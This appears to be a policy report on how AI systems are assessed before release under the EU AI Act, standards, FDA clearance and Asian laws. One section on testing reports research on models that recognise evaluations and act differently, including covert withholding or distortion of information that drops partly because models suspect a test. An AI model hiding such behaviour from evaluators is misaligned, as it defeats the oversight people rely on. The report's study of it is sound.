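Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup* that the European association of medical device assessors feared a shortage of organisations able to review AI devices, which could "massively hinder" the Act. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reported that some states were also late in appointing the authorities that designate these organisations.

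To avoid a bottleneck, the amendment lets existing notified bodies for medical devices and other products assess the AI requirements, provided that an authority has already checked certain aspects of their competence and independence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act within 18 months of the amendment's entry into force, by late January 2028. One recital seems to limit their temporary power to assess AI systems to those 18 months, in which case the power would end about six months before the rules for medical devices apply. The article itself sets only a deadline for applying, and a recital cannot override it, but a body whose application is still pending in August 2028 could face a dispute over its certificates.

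Experience with medical devices gives good reason to expect delays. Stricter EU device rules, adopted in 2017, began to apply in 2021. According to the Commission, by October 2022 manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications for certificates under the new rules, and notified bodies had issued 1,990, about a quarter of that number. In 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for existing devices to 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk. The comparison is imperfect, since those bodies had to reassess thousands of older products, whereas the AI Act exempts older systems that haven't changed. But AI assessment needs machine learning specialists, whom developers also want to hire.

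### Self-assessment or outside assessment

The Act relies heavily on internal control partly because capacity is limited. A recital describes this as suitable for an initial phase, because professional certifiers know product safety better than the risks of systems such as recruitment software. Supporters can also argue that outside assessment costs too much, that developers understand their systems best, and that penalties will deter false declarations.

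The argument about **cost** rests largely on estimates from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment. For an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, the assessment estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verification another €3,000 to €7,500 (the upper figure is about 4.4% of the system's value). These estimates are based on assumed working times and standard wages, not observed costs, and they concern the first draft of the law. A supporting study estimated that a company without a quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 setting one up and about €71,400 a year maintaining it.

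Those larger sums would be a heavy burden for a small developer, but they do little to support self-assessment, because a developer needs the quality management system whoever checks it. Only the extra cost of the outside check counts against outside assessment. That cost may well exceed the 2021 estimate, especially if notified bodies are scarce and charge more. Delay could matter more than fees to a firm that updates its product every month.

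Developers know which data they discarded and which tests went badly, and an outsider may need weeks to learn as much. But developers also have a financial interest in a favourable result, and a team that overlooked career gaps while building the ranking program is likely to overlook them again when reviewing it. Jacobs and colleagues add that internal control involves only a one-time check of the quality management system, whereas a notified body returns to see whether the company follows its own procedures. The four researchers work for Germany's national accreditation body, which has an interest in outside assessment, but their point about repeated checks follows directly from the two annexes.

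The deterrent effect of **penalties** depends on the chance of getting caught. Breaching a developer's duties can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever is lower. If the firm with the ranking program has a turnover of €2 million, its maximum fine is 3% of that, or €60,000. Skipping a €7,500 verification would then save money on average if the chance of being fined, even at the maximum, were below 12.5% (€7,500 / €60,000). An order to stop selling the program could hurt the firm more than the fine. But either penalty requires an authority to discover the problem, and rejected applicants can seldom tell that they have a reason to complain.

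Despite these objections, notified bodies might not do better in every case. Developers choose and pay them, except where the AI Office is in charge, and inspectors who depend on their clients for income have failed in other industries. An assessor who never thinks to test for career gaps would also miss the fault in the ranking program. The case for outside assessment is strongest where affected people cannot easily detect mistakes, as in recruitment, but the Act requires it mainly for products that can cause physical harm.

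Article 43(6) allows the Commission to extend outside assessment to the other listed uses without new legislation. Before doing so, the Commission must consider how well internal control prevents or reduces risks and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Neither procedure is mandatory yet, so there is no record of how often developers wrongly declare that their systems comply. The declarations will not show this, because a developer that finds its system non-compliant cannot lawfully sign one. To measure this, the Commission will need authorities to inspect a sample of self-assessed systems, including ones that nobody has complained about.

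## Technical standards and what testing can prove

Technical standards are meant to turn the AI Act's broad phrases, such as "appropriate" accuracy, into instructions engineers can follow. A Commission spokesman told Euronews (2025) that developers do not have to use the standards, but that compliance is much easier with them.

### How a standard gains legal force

The Commission starts the process with a standardisation request, which lists the legal requirements that the standard should cover. For the AI Act, it sent the request to CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies. They had set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Experts join the committee through their national body, and its working groups write the drafts. Each draft goes through a public enquiry, in which outsiders can comment and the national bodies vote. A second vote normally follows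 before publication.

Commission officials attend the meetings as observers. Seven were registered with JTC 21 in February 2026, according to the European Commission's reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. They explain the law to the experts but do not draft or vote. When a standard is finished, Commission staff assess it against a checklist. The text should agree with the law and leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product, not the company's competence or resources. The Commission can reject a standard but cannot rewrite its technical content. If it accepts the standard, it publishes the reference in the Official Journal, a step known as citation.

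Only citation creates the presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on these standards explains that the presumption shifts the burden of proof to public authorities. The firm with the ranking program has to persuade an inspector that its checks for bias satisfy Article 10, unless it has followed a cited standard on data, in which case the inspector has to show that the checks are inadequate.

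The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard addresses, and an annex to each standard matches its clauses to articles of the Act. An authority can also rebut the presumption, for instance with tests showing that the program gives parents lower scores. If a member state or the European Parliament objects that a cited standard falls short of the law, the Commission must decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. A developer may use another method that meets the Act's requirements, but loses the presumption by doing so.

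### Missed deadlines

The Commission made its request in May 2023, before the Act was final, and set a deadline of April 2025, which was later extended to August 2025. In April 2025, CEN-CENELEC told Euronews that the work would continue into 2026.

Adam Leon Smith, a standards specialist who writes about JTC 21, gives several reasons for the delay. The committee is unusually large and varied for a standards committee, and its members have to reach consensus. The Commission had also asked for standards in areas with no established practice to write down. The drafts also needed a lot of work. About a dozen officials reviewed all of them in February 2025, two months before the original deadline, and found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together.

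In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to deliver the standards by the end of 2026. According to a summary on the Longterm Wiki, one measure lets them publish a draft directly after a positive vote in the public enquiry. This saves months but removes a check on the final text.

The rules for listed uses such as recruitment were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but developers had no finished standard to follow. This was one reason the European Union postponed the high-risk rules. The Commission had proposed applying the rules only after it had confirmed that standards or other support were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. The legislators kept the dates but dropped the condition, so the rules will apply then even if the standards are late again. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports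 that the Commission is drafting guidelines for that case. Guidelines can help a developer understand the law, but following them does not create a presumption of conformity.

### EN 18286 and the missing standards

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to complete this process. Its public enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, and the final vote closed on 11 June. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, CEN-CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's decision citing it took effect on 14 October.

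EN 18286 covers Article 17, on the developer's quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes it as a clearer way to show conformity with that article. The standard also covers risk management, monitoring after release and incident reporting, because Article 17 requires procedures for all three. But a firm that follows EN 18286 gains no presumption that its AI system meets Articles 9 to 15.

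Even the presumption for Article 17 is open to a technical objection, because the European Commission's revised standardisation request described the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, written while the standard was still a draft, Leon Smith said only that it would "hopefully" confer a presumption. By citing EN 18286, the Commission has evidently accepted that the presumption extends to Article 17, but that does not bind a court.

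Many companies had hoped to rely on ISO/IEC 42001, the international AI management standard published in December 2023. The Commission rejected it for Article 17 because its concept of risk and its objective differ from the Act's. ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which a company can read as uncertainty about its own goals. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286, which CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reproduces in part, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and counts interference with fundamental rights as harm. The firm with the ranking program could therefore treat career gaps mainly as a risk of losing customers under the international standard, but would have to consider what happens to applicants under the European one. ISO/IEC 42001 does also require an assessment of how a system may affect individuals and society, but it lets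 a company choose from a list of controls, and Leon Smith notes that a harmonised standard may not leave such choices to the developer.

The Commission requested standards in ten areas, but in early December 2026 only quality management had a cited standard. The other nine areas are risk management, data, logging, information for deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. Some of these standards are well advanced. The cybersecurity standard, CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026), for example, was available as a draft in July. For now, the firm with the ranking program can organise its procedures around a cited standard, but it has none for checking its data or measuring the program's accuracy.

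### Good procedures and good products

EN 18286 is a process standard. It sets out how a company should work, whereas a performance standard sets out what a product must achieve in a test. The Commission's checklist favours requirements for products, but Article 17 is about the company, so a standard for it almost had to be about procedures.

Suppose the firm with the ranking program follows EN 18286 carefully. It appoints someone responsible for quality, writes a procedure for testing and sets a measurable objective that the program should agree with past recruiters on at least 90% of applicants. The program reaches 92%. The firm also compares the average ranks of men and women, finds a small difference and records why it considers this acceptable. It handles complaints promptly and reviews its procedures every year.

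The firm has followed its procedures, but it is selling a poor hiring program that ranks parents lower. Past recruiters passed over people with career gaps, so a program that copies them scores well when tested for agreement with their decisions. Comparing men and women reveals little, because most applicants of either sex have no gap.

An auditor checking this firm against EN 18286 would mostly look at whether it set objectives, carried out its tests and corrected the faults it found. The draft defines quality as compliance with the Act, so the firm arguably does not satisfy it, but the standard contains no test that would expose this particular fault. The draft also has an annex on consulting people whose rights may be at stake, and a parents' organisation would probably have mentioned career gaps, but the annex is informative, so firms can ignore it.

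A performance standard for the same program might require testing it on 1,000 pairs of CVs, identical except that one has a two-year gap, and allow the CV with the gap to rank no more than three places lower on average. Anyone could repeat that test. But the standard would apply only to ranking programs, and its drafters would have to justify the three-place limit. EN 18286 applies to every sector and gives inspectors records they can check. Developers of most high-risk systems will need both kinds of standard.

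### How many tests are enough

Even with a clear pass mark, a developer needs a surprising number of tests to show that failures are rare. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each use, and the trials are independent, so that one result has no bearing on the next. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

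(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which for small *p* gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, a developer can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 failure-free trials, the developer can claim a failure rate below about 1 in 100. Claiming a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes 3/0.0001 = 30,000 failure-free trials, or about 47,400 trials if one fails.

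If a system completes 30,000 trials without a failure, testers can state with 95% confidence that it fails at most once in 10,000 uses. This means that a system which fails once in 10,000 uses would pass the test only 5% of the time, not that the tested system has a 95% chance of being safe. A developer who tests twenty versions with that failure rate can expect one of them to pass, so a report of a perfect test is worth much less if it omits how many earlier versions failed.

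In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars. American drivers then caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no deadlier, a company would have had to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would have needed about 12.5 years. Driverless fleets are much larger now, but the calculation still shows why rare accidents are hard to rule out by testing before release.

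The scan reader needs fewer trials because its target of finding 95% of tumours allows a higher failure rate. Suppose it misses 40 of 1,000 tumours in a test, or 4%. The upper bound on its true miss rate is then slightly above 5%, so the result does not quite prove that the program meets its target. If one patient in a hundred has a tumour, a developer testing on ordinary patients would need about 100,000 of them to find 1,000 tumours.

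To test the ranking program, the developer has to compare groups. Suppose the program shortlists 30% of applicants without a career gap and 25% of equally qualified applicants with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about 1,250 applicants in each group. A small firm may not have that many CVs with gaps, but it can use fewer if it compares pairs of CVs that are identical except for the gap.

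### What breaks the calculation

All these figures hold only if the test cases are a random sample of real use. Suppose the scan-reading program misses 2% of tumours on scans from new machines and 12% on scans from old ones. If 90% of the test scans come from new machines, the overall miss rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12% = 3%, and the program passes comfortably. In a hospital where 60% of scans come from old machines, the rate is 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 12% = 8%. A larger test with the same mix of machines would only estimate the 3% rate more precisely.

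Failures may also depend on each other. If an old machine blurs its images, the program is likely to fail on many of them, so a thousand scans from that machine provide much less information than a thousand from different machines. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of trials in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group. With 30,000 scans from 30 machines and a correlation of only 0.01, the divisor is 1 + 999 × 0.01, or about 11, which makes the test equivalent to roughly 2,700 independent trials. If the program passed without a failure, the test would support a claimed failure rate of about 1 in 900 rather than 1 in 10,000.

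Updates cause a different problem, because a test result applies only to the version that the developer tested. After a small change, some of the old evidence still applies, but the formula cannot show how much. Repeating the same test for every version helps only up to a point. If the developer retrains the scan reader every six months and keeps adjusting it until it passes a fixed test, the program gradually becomes fitted to the scans in that test. Its score can then rise while its performance on new patients stays the same or gets worse. To avoid this, the developer needs test scans that nobody has used to adjust the program.

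The assumption fails in a more troubling way when a model can tell that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate a random test example as more test-like than a random example from real use 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing.

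A safety test can mislead if the model recognises it and behaves differently as a result. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly withholding or distorting information, and the rate of such actions in their tests dropped from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and their experiments indicated that this awareness itself reduced the covert behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and that dangerous capabilities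 could go undetected as a result.

If a model suspects it is being tested, even 30,000 successful trials would only establish how it behaves under that suspicion. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the suspicion in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*. They trained a model to behave differently in tests, then altered its internal activity during a test to make it behave as it would in real use. This worked, but they had built the behaviour in and knew what to look for.

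The problem hardly affects the scan reader if it is a narrow program that only processes images. The ranking program is more exposed because it runs on a general-purpose model. A thousand pairs of near-identical CVs look like a test for bias, and the model might treat them evenly while still marking down real applicants with gaps in their CVs. Nobody has shown that hiring software does this. The firm could reduce the risk by hiding its test CVs among real applications and by checking the program's results after release.

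### Who should decide on fundamental rights

A test can measure how far applicants with career gaps fall down a list, but it cannot determine how large a fall is acceptable. If a harmonised standard sets that limit, inspectors across the Union must start from a threshold for discrimination chosen by private organisations. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, objects in *Bias baked in* (2025) that technology companies are in this way writing the rules for their own products behind closed doors.

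The legal part of the objection is well founded. In the *James Elliott Construction* case (2016), the Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in 2024 it ruled that the public interest can require their disclosure. Yet the committee's minutes are not public, and its code of conduct forbids participants to reveal each other's identities or employers without consent. The Commission told the Ombudsman that even it could not see the experts' professional affiliations on the committee's platform.

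The claim that industry dominates the committee is harder to check. *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns* reports that Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members and found that 55% represented companies or consultancies and 9% civil society. In response, the Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Different labels may partly explain the gap, since an independent expert can also be a consultant with corporate clients. Neither count shows who wrote the decisive clauses, which depends on who can afford to attend years of meetings. The European Trade Union Confederation receives on average €366,000 a year from the EU for all its work on standards, of which AI is one part.

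In defence of the system, the Commission points out that it defines the task, follows the drafting and decides whether to cite the result, and that member states and the Parliament can object. It also argues that writing technical rules takes industrial expertise. Groups outside big business have some influence. An association of small firms leads the working group responsible for EN 18286, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to that standard from the start.

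These safeguards are better suited to technical errors than to disputes about values. The Commission tells standards writers in its checklist to avoid interpreting legal requirements, but they cannot set a pass mark for bias without deciding how much is too much. If they leave the number out, as they can in a process standard, each developer has to choose it, and developers are even less accountable than a committee. It would be better for lawmakers or a public authority to set the limits that involve rights, and for engineers to standardise the methods of measurement.

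The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, has concentrated on secrecy. In April 2026 she wrote to the Commission's president that important issues remained because the standards form part of EU law and can affect fundamental rights (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). Her inquiry ended on 25 November without a finding of maladministration, according to the case record published with the Commission's reply. Two days later she announced in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) that she had nevertheless asked for more openness.

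The Act also contains an alternative to private standards. Under Article 41, as adopted in 2024, the Commission can write common specifications if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline, depart from the request or do too little to protect fundamental rights. It can do so only where no cited standard covers the requirement and none is likely within a reasonable time. Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, but developers who do not follow them must justify their own solution as at least equivalent.

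The Commission said in February 2026 that it had no plans for common specifications, although it would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. Using common specifications would leave the decision to a public institution that has to answer for it. But the Commission would need the technical expertise it now gets from the committee, and it would adopt the text with a committee of national officials, without a vote in the European Parliament.

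## Approval by a public authority: medical software, vehicles and national AI laws

With common specifications, public authorities would set the rules, but most developers would still assess their own compliance. Some regimes instead require an authority to approve each product before release.

Under approval, a public authority must authorise the product before it goes on sale. Under declaration, the developer decides that the product complies, releases it and answers for that decision later. Under filing, the developer must submit information before or around release, and the authority may object. If the authority does nothing, a product that needs approval stays off the market, while a filed product can go on sale once any waiting period ends. A product released by declaration may never come to the authority's attention.

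Under the EU AI Act's internal control procedure, the developer itself declares that its system complies. A notified body's certificate is closer to approval by a public authority, although the developer chooses and pays the body that issues it.

| Regime | Who decides before release | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic software in the United States | The federal device regulator | Approval |
| Cars in the EU | A national authority | Approval |
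| Cars in the United States | The manufacturer | Declaration |
| Public generative AI services in China | The internet regulator | Filing in law, close to approval in practice |
| High-impact AI in South Korea | The developer | Declaration |
| High-risk AI in Vietnam | The developer or an assessment body, depending on the system | Declaration or outside certification |

### Medical software in the United States

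The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers three main routes to market. Premarket approval, the strictest, is for high-risk devices and requires clinical evidence. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. The 510(k) route, named after a section of the statute, is for devices that resemble one already legally on sale. The FDA "clears" 510(k) devices and reserves the word "approval" for premarket approval, but under all three routes the developer must wait for the agency's decision.

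The FDA updated its public list of AI devices on 4 September 2026, according to its news page *CDRH New*. Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* counts 1,614 devices on the list then. Of these, 1,553 (96%) came through the 510(k) route, 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of the 1,614.

FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)* explains that a device must be "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one, called the predicate. It must have the same intended use and either the same technological characteristics or different ones that raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness. If the technology differs, the developer must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The agency usually decides within 90 days and does not normally inspect the developer's facilities first.

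The developer of the scan reader could choose as its predicate a cleared program that looks for the same tumours, compare the two on similar scans, and might never have to show that patients live longer. Standards can also slip over a chain of such comparisons. Suppose the original program finds 95% of tumours and each successor finds one percentage point fewer than its predicate. If reviewers accept each drop because it seems trivial, the fifth successor finds only 90%. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* warns that gaps in evidence can pass down such chains, since many predicates lack rigorous clinical validation.

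### Approving future updates in advance

A developer who changes a cleared device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness normally needs a new clearance. A predetermined change control plan removes this requirement for updates the developer can describe in advance. A plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, under any of the three routes. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), and the 2024 edition sets out the details with examples.

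For the scan reader, the description might list two changes: retraining every six months to find more tumours, and support for two more scanner models. The protocol might require a test on scans of 1,000 tumours. The scans must come from hospitals that supplied no training data, and the developer must not have used them to test any earlier version. To pass, a new version must miss at most 38 tumours, which gives 95% confidence that its true miss rate is below 5%, and raise no more false alarms than the version in use. The risk assessment might list the risk that training on new scanners could make the program worse on old ones, so the protocol sets a separate pass mark for each scanner model.

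If the next version misses 31 tumours and meets the other conditions, the developer can release it without asking the FDA again. The developer records the results and tells hospitals how performance has changed. If the version misses 45, the developer cannot release it under the plan.

The developer also has to follow the agreed method. Suppose too few outside hospitals send scans, and the developer fills the gap with scans from a hospital that supplied training data. The program might pass the test easily, but it would probably need a new clearance because the developer did not follow the protocol. If the developer released it without one, the FDA could seize the product or seek a court order.

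The plan does not cover new functions. In one of the FDA's examples, software checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes. The developer may retrain it to find more of them and extend it to other X-ray machines, as planned. But adding detection of collapsed lungs requires a new submission, even though the new function is just as accurate.

The plans also limit how far unreviewed updates can lower the standard for other products. A competitor that uses the scan reader as its predicate must compare its program with the version the FDA reviewed, not one updated under the plan, until the agency clears the updated version in a later submission.

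Most developers do not yet use these plans. In *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026), the consultancy Innolitics counted 86 AI devices authorised between April and June. The records for 12 of them mentioned a plan.

### Recalls after clearance

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched the FDA's recall database in November 2024 for 950 AI devices that the agency had authorised. They found that 60 of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled, some more than once. Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about double the proportion reported for all 510(k) devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the events.

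Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Odds differ from probability, so if 4% of devices with reported validation had a recall, for example, about 10% of the others would have had one. The estimate adjusts for the type of company, the medical specialty and whether the FDA cleared the device before 2020.

The link between missing clinical tests and recalls does not prove that testing would have prevented the recalls, since companies that skip such tests may also be careless in other ways. Lee and colleagues found that recalls were even more strongly linked to a company being publicly traded, perhaps partly because such companies sell more widely and more users find more faults. They also relied on public summaries, which may omit tests that a company carried out, and could not count faults that developers fixed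 through ordinary software updates.

A newer analysis, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker link between the lack of a clinical study and recalls. It followed 903 devices up to August 2024, 43 of which were recalled. The raw recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical study and 2.6% for devices with one, but much of that gap disappeared after adjustment for other characteristics. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, with widely overlapping uncertainty ranges. For devices whose records did not show whether a study had been done, the estimated risk was 1.39 times that of devices with one, but the interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with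 no difference.

Hardware mattered more, as companies recalled 12.1% of the products that combined software with a physical device but only 2.1% of standalone programs like the scan reader. The two studies cover mostly the same devices, so they don't independently confirm each other. Together they make missing clinical evidence a plausible warning sign, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

### The FDA's refusal to exempt scan readers

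The radiology company Harrison.ai sought to exempt several kinds of scan-reading software from 510(k) review. A manufacturer that already had a clearance for one such product could have released others of the same kind without review if it monitored them after release and met other conditions. In *Closing the AI innovation gap*, the company argued that the United States could be short of 42,000 radiologists by 2033. It blamed regulation for the low use of AI there, which it put at about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks, far less than in Europe or the Asia-Pacific region.

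Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the FDA refused the exemption on 1 April 2026. The agency had looked at several years of successful applications for one type of scan reader and found that it had put every one on hold at some point, each time partly because of flaws in the performance tests or their results. Many of these applications came from manufacturers that already had a clearance for similar software, which undermines the idea that one clearance proves a company competent to release its next product without FDA review.

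Harrison.ai had also argued that radiologists would notice if a program got worse. The FDA replied that radiologists often cannot know the true diagnosis when they read the scan. In breast screening, for example, it may take a biopsy to tell whether the program raised a false alarm. RSNA, a society of radiologists, objected that the exemption would cover entirely new products as well as small improvements. The FDA suggested that manufacturers use change control plans instead.

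### Vehicles

European Union law requires a public authority to approve each type of car before it is sold. The manufacturer applies to the authority of one member state, and a technical service tests a representative vehicle. After approval, the manufacturer can sell cars of that type throughout the Union and certifies that each one matches the approved type. In the United States, the manufacturer certifies that its cars meet the federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration does not approve cars before sale, but it tests some afterwards, investigates defects and can order recalls.

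The same division applies to automated driving. Under Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, a manufacturer of a fully automated driving system must show the authority how the system copes with ordinary traffic, dangerous situations and its own failures. The authority audits the manufacturer's safety management and tests the system on tracks and public roads. As adopted in 2022, the rules allowed only small series, up to 1,500 passenger cars of each type a year. A national authority can grant provisional approval to a new technology that does not fit the existing rules, but this approval is valid only in its own country until the Commission authorises the full one. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for a separate authorisation of self-driving vehicles.

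The American federal standards deal mainly with equipment such as brakes and airbags, and do not specify how well software must drive. A manufacturer can therefore add an automated driving system to an otherwise conventional car and certify the car without the federal government assessing the system. A car without a steering wheel may need an exemption from standards written for human drivers, and federal rules have traditionally limited these exemptions to 2,500 vehicles a year.

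Some US states also require their own permits for driverless cars. In October 2023 California suspended the permits of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, after one of its driverless cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. An authority that grants permits can also withdraw them quickly, without first having to prove a defect.

The Volkswagen scandal is better evidence about prior approval than a comparison of road deaths in Europe and America, where roads, speeds and driving habits also differ. The company sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. European authorities had approved the cars, and so had the US Environmental Protection Agency, which certifies emissions before sale even though the US road safety regulator does not certify cars. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered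 the higher emissions by measuring them on the road. Prior approval failed on both continents because the authorities relied on a test that the software could detect.

### China, South Korea and Vietnam

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Under Article 17, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment, and its developer must file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The general rules on algorithms allow ten working days after launch for this filing. In practice, however, the developer of a public chatbot submits its assessment through the regulator's provincial office and launches only after the national office accepts it. A company that builds on a model already on the regulator's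 list usually completes a simpler local registration.

A technical document from 2024, which later became the basis of a national standard, describes the assessment. The developer prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from content against "core socialist values" to discrimination and unreliable answers. It then draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers to these must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample of questions that it should answer. A model that gives 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 can therefore pass, and the test would seldom detect a failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses.

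These measures exclude services not offered to the public, so they would probably not cover the ranking program if its developer sold it only to employers.

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes three sets of duties: transparency duties for generative and high-impact AI, safety duties for the most powerful models, and wider duties for high-impact AI. High-impact AI includes certain medical uses and systems that make important judgements about people, such as in hiring. Before release, a company must work out whether its product is high-impact. It can ask the science ministry to confirm its answer but does not need the ministry's permission to launch.

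The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* explains that the duties for high-impact AI are in Articles 33 to 35. The developer of the ranking program must manage risks, be able to explain results as far as technically possible, protect users, arrange human supervision and keep records. It must also tell users in advance that the product uses AI. Under the Act, companies should try to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights, but this assessment is not a condition for release. Enforcement has hardly begun. Yoo (2026) reported a grace period of at least a year for investigations and fines, which will last until at least late January 2027. The law firm Shin & Kim notes that the sanctions include corrective orders as well as fines.

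Vietnam comes closer to the European model. The National Assembly's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) took effect on 1 March 2026. The developer places its system in one of three risk tiers and notifies the science ministry of the result if the risk is medium or high. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Artificial Intelligence including conformity assessment requirement for high-risk AI systems*, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before use and again after significant changes. A recognised assessment organisation must assess any system that the government designates for mandatory certification. Developers of other high-risk systems can do the assessment themselves or hire such an organisation.

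These duties became concrete only on 15 August, when, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a government decision listing 46 AI systems took effect. Existing high-risk systems in education, healthcare and banking have until September 2027 to comply, and other existing high-risk systems have until 1 March 2027. A hospital in Hanoi can therefore keep using an older scan reader for now, but a new high-risk one must be assessed first.

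### Harm prevented and time lost

None of this evidence directly measures how much harm prior approval prevents. Recall studies include only products that passed review, and nobody can count the injuries that rejected products would have caused. The three Asian regimes are too recent, or publish too little, to fill the gap. The best sign that review works is that the FDA found it had put every application of one type on hold, so developers had to correct their tests or explain the results. But the agency was defending its own role, and a flawed test does not always mean a dangerous product. Approval may also lead developers to test more carefully because they expect an expert to read the results, an effect that holds do not show.

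The harm from delay is just as hard to measure. The FDA usually takes 90 days, not counting time when an application is on hold. Yet it cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025, so review has not closed the market. Harrison.ai's figure of 1% may be due as much to insurers who do not pay for AI readings, or to hospitals that see little benefit, as to regulation.

A rough calculation shows that the value of review depends on how many poor products developers would release without it. Suppose a good scan reader would help hospitals find 20 more tumours a month, a bad one would make them miss 20 more, and review takes three months. Delaying a good program then means that 3 × 20 = 60 tumours are found late or never. In Ren and colleagues' data, half of the recalls came within about 15 months of authorisation, so a bad program might do harm for that long, making hospitals miss 15 × 20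 = 300 tumours. If review stops every bad program, its benefits and harms balance when one program in six is bad, because delaying the five good ones affects 5 × 60 = 300 tumours. If review misses some bad programs, its benefits outweigh the delay only when a larger share is bad. The share of bad programs that developers would release without review cannot be estimated from the recall studies.

### General-purpose models

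Experience with medical devices is a weak guide to general-purpose models. According to Mesko, none of the devices authorised by September 2026 uses generative AI, so the recall studies contain no example of it. The FDA has only begun to work out an approach. Its discussion paper of 18 August (FDA, 2026) asked for comments on generative AI devices and warned that they may bring "unique risks". *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) describes the framework's central idea as judging a device by how independently it acts and how serious an error would be. The Chamber, a business lobby, supports the idea but warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access.

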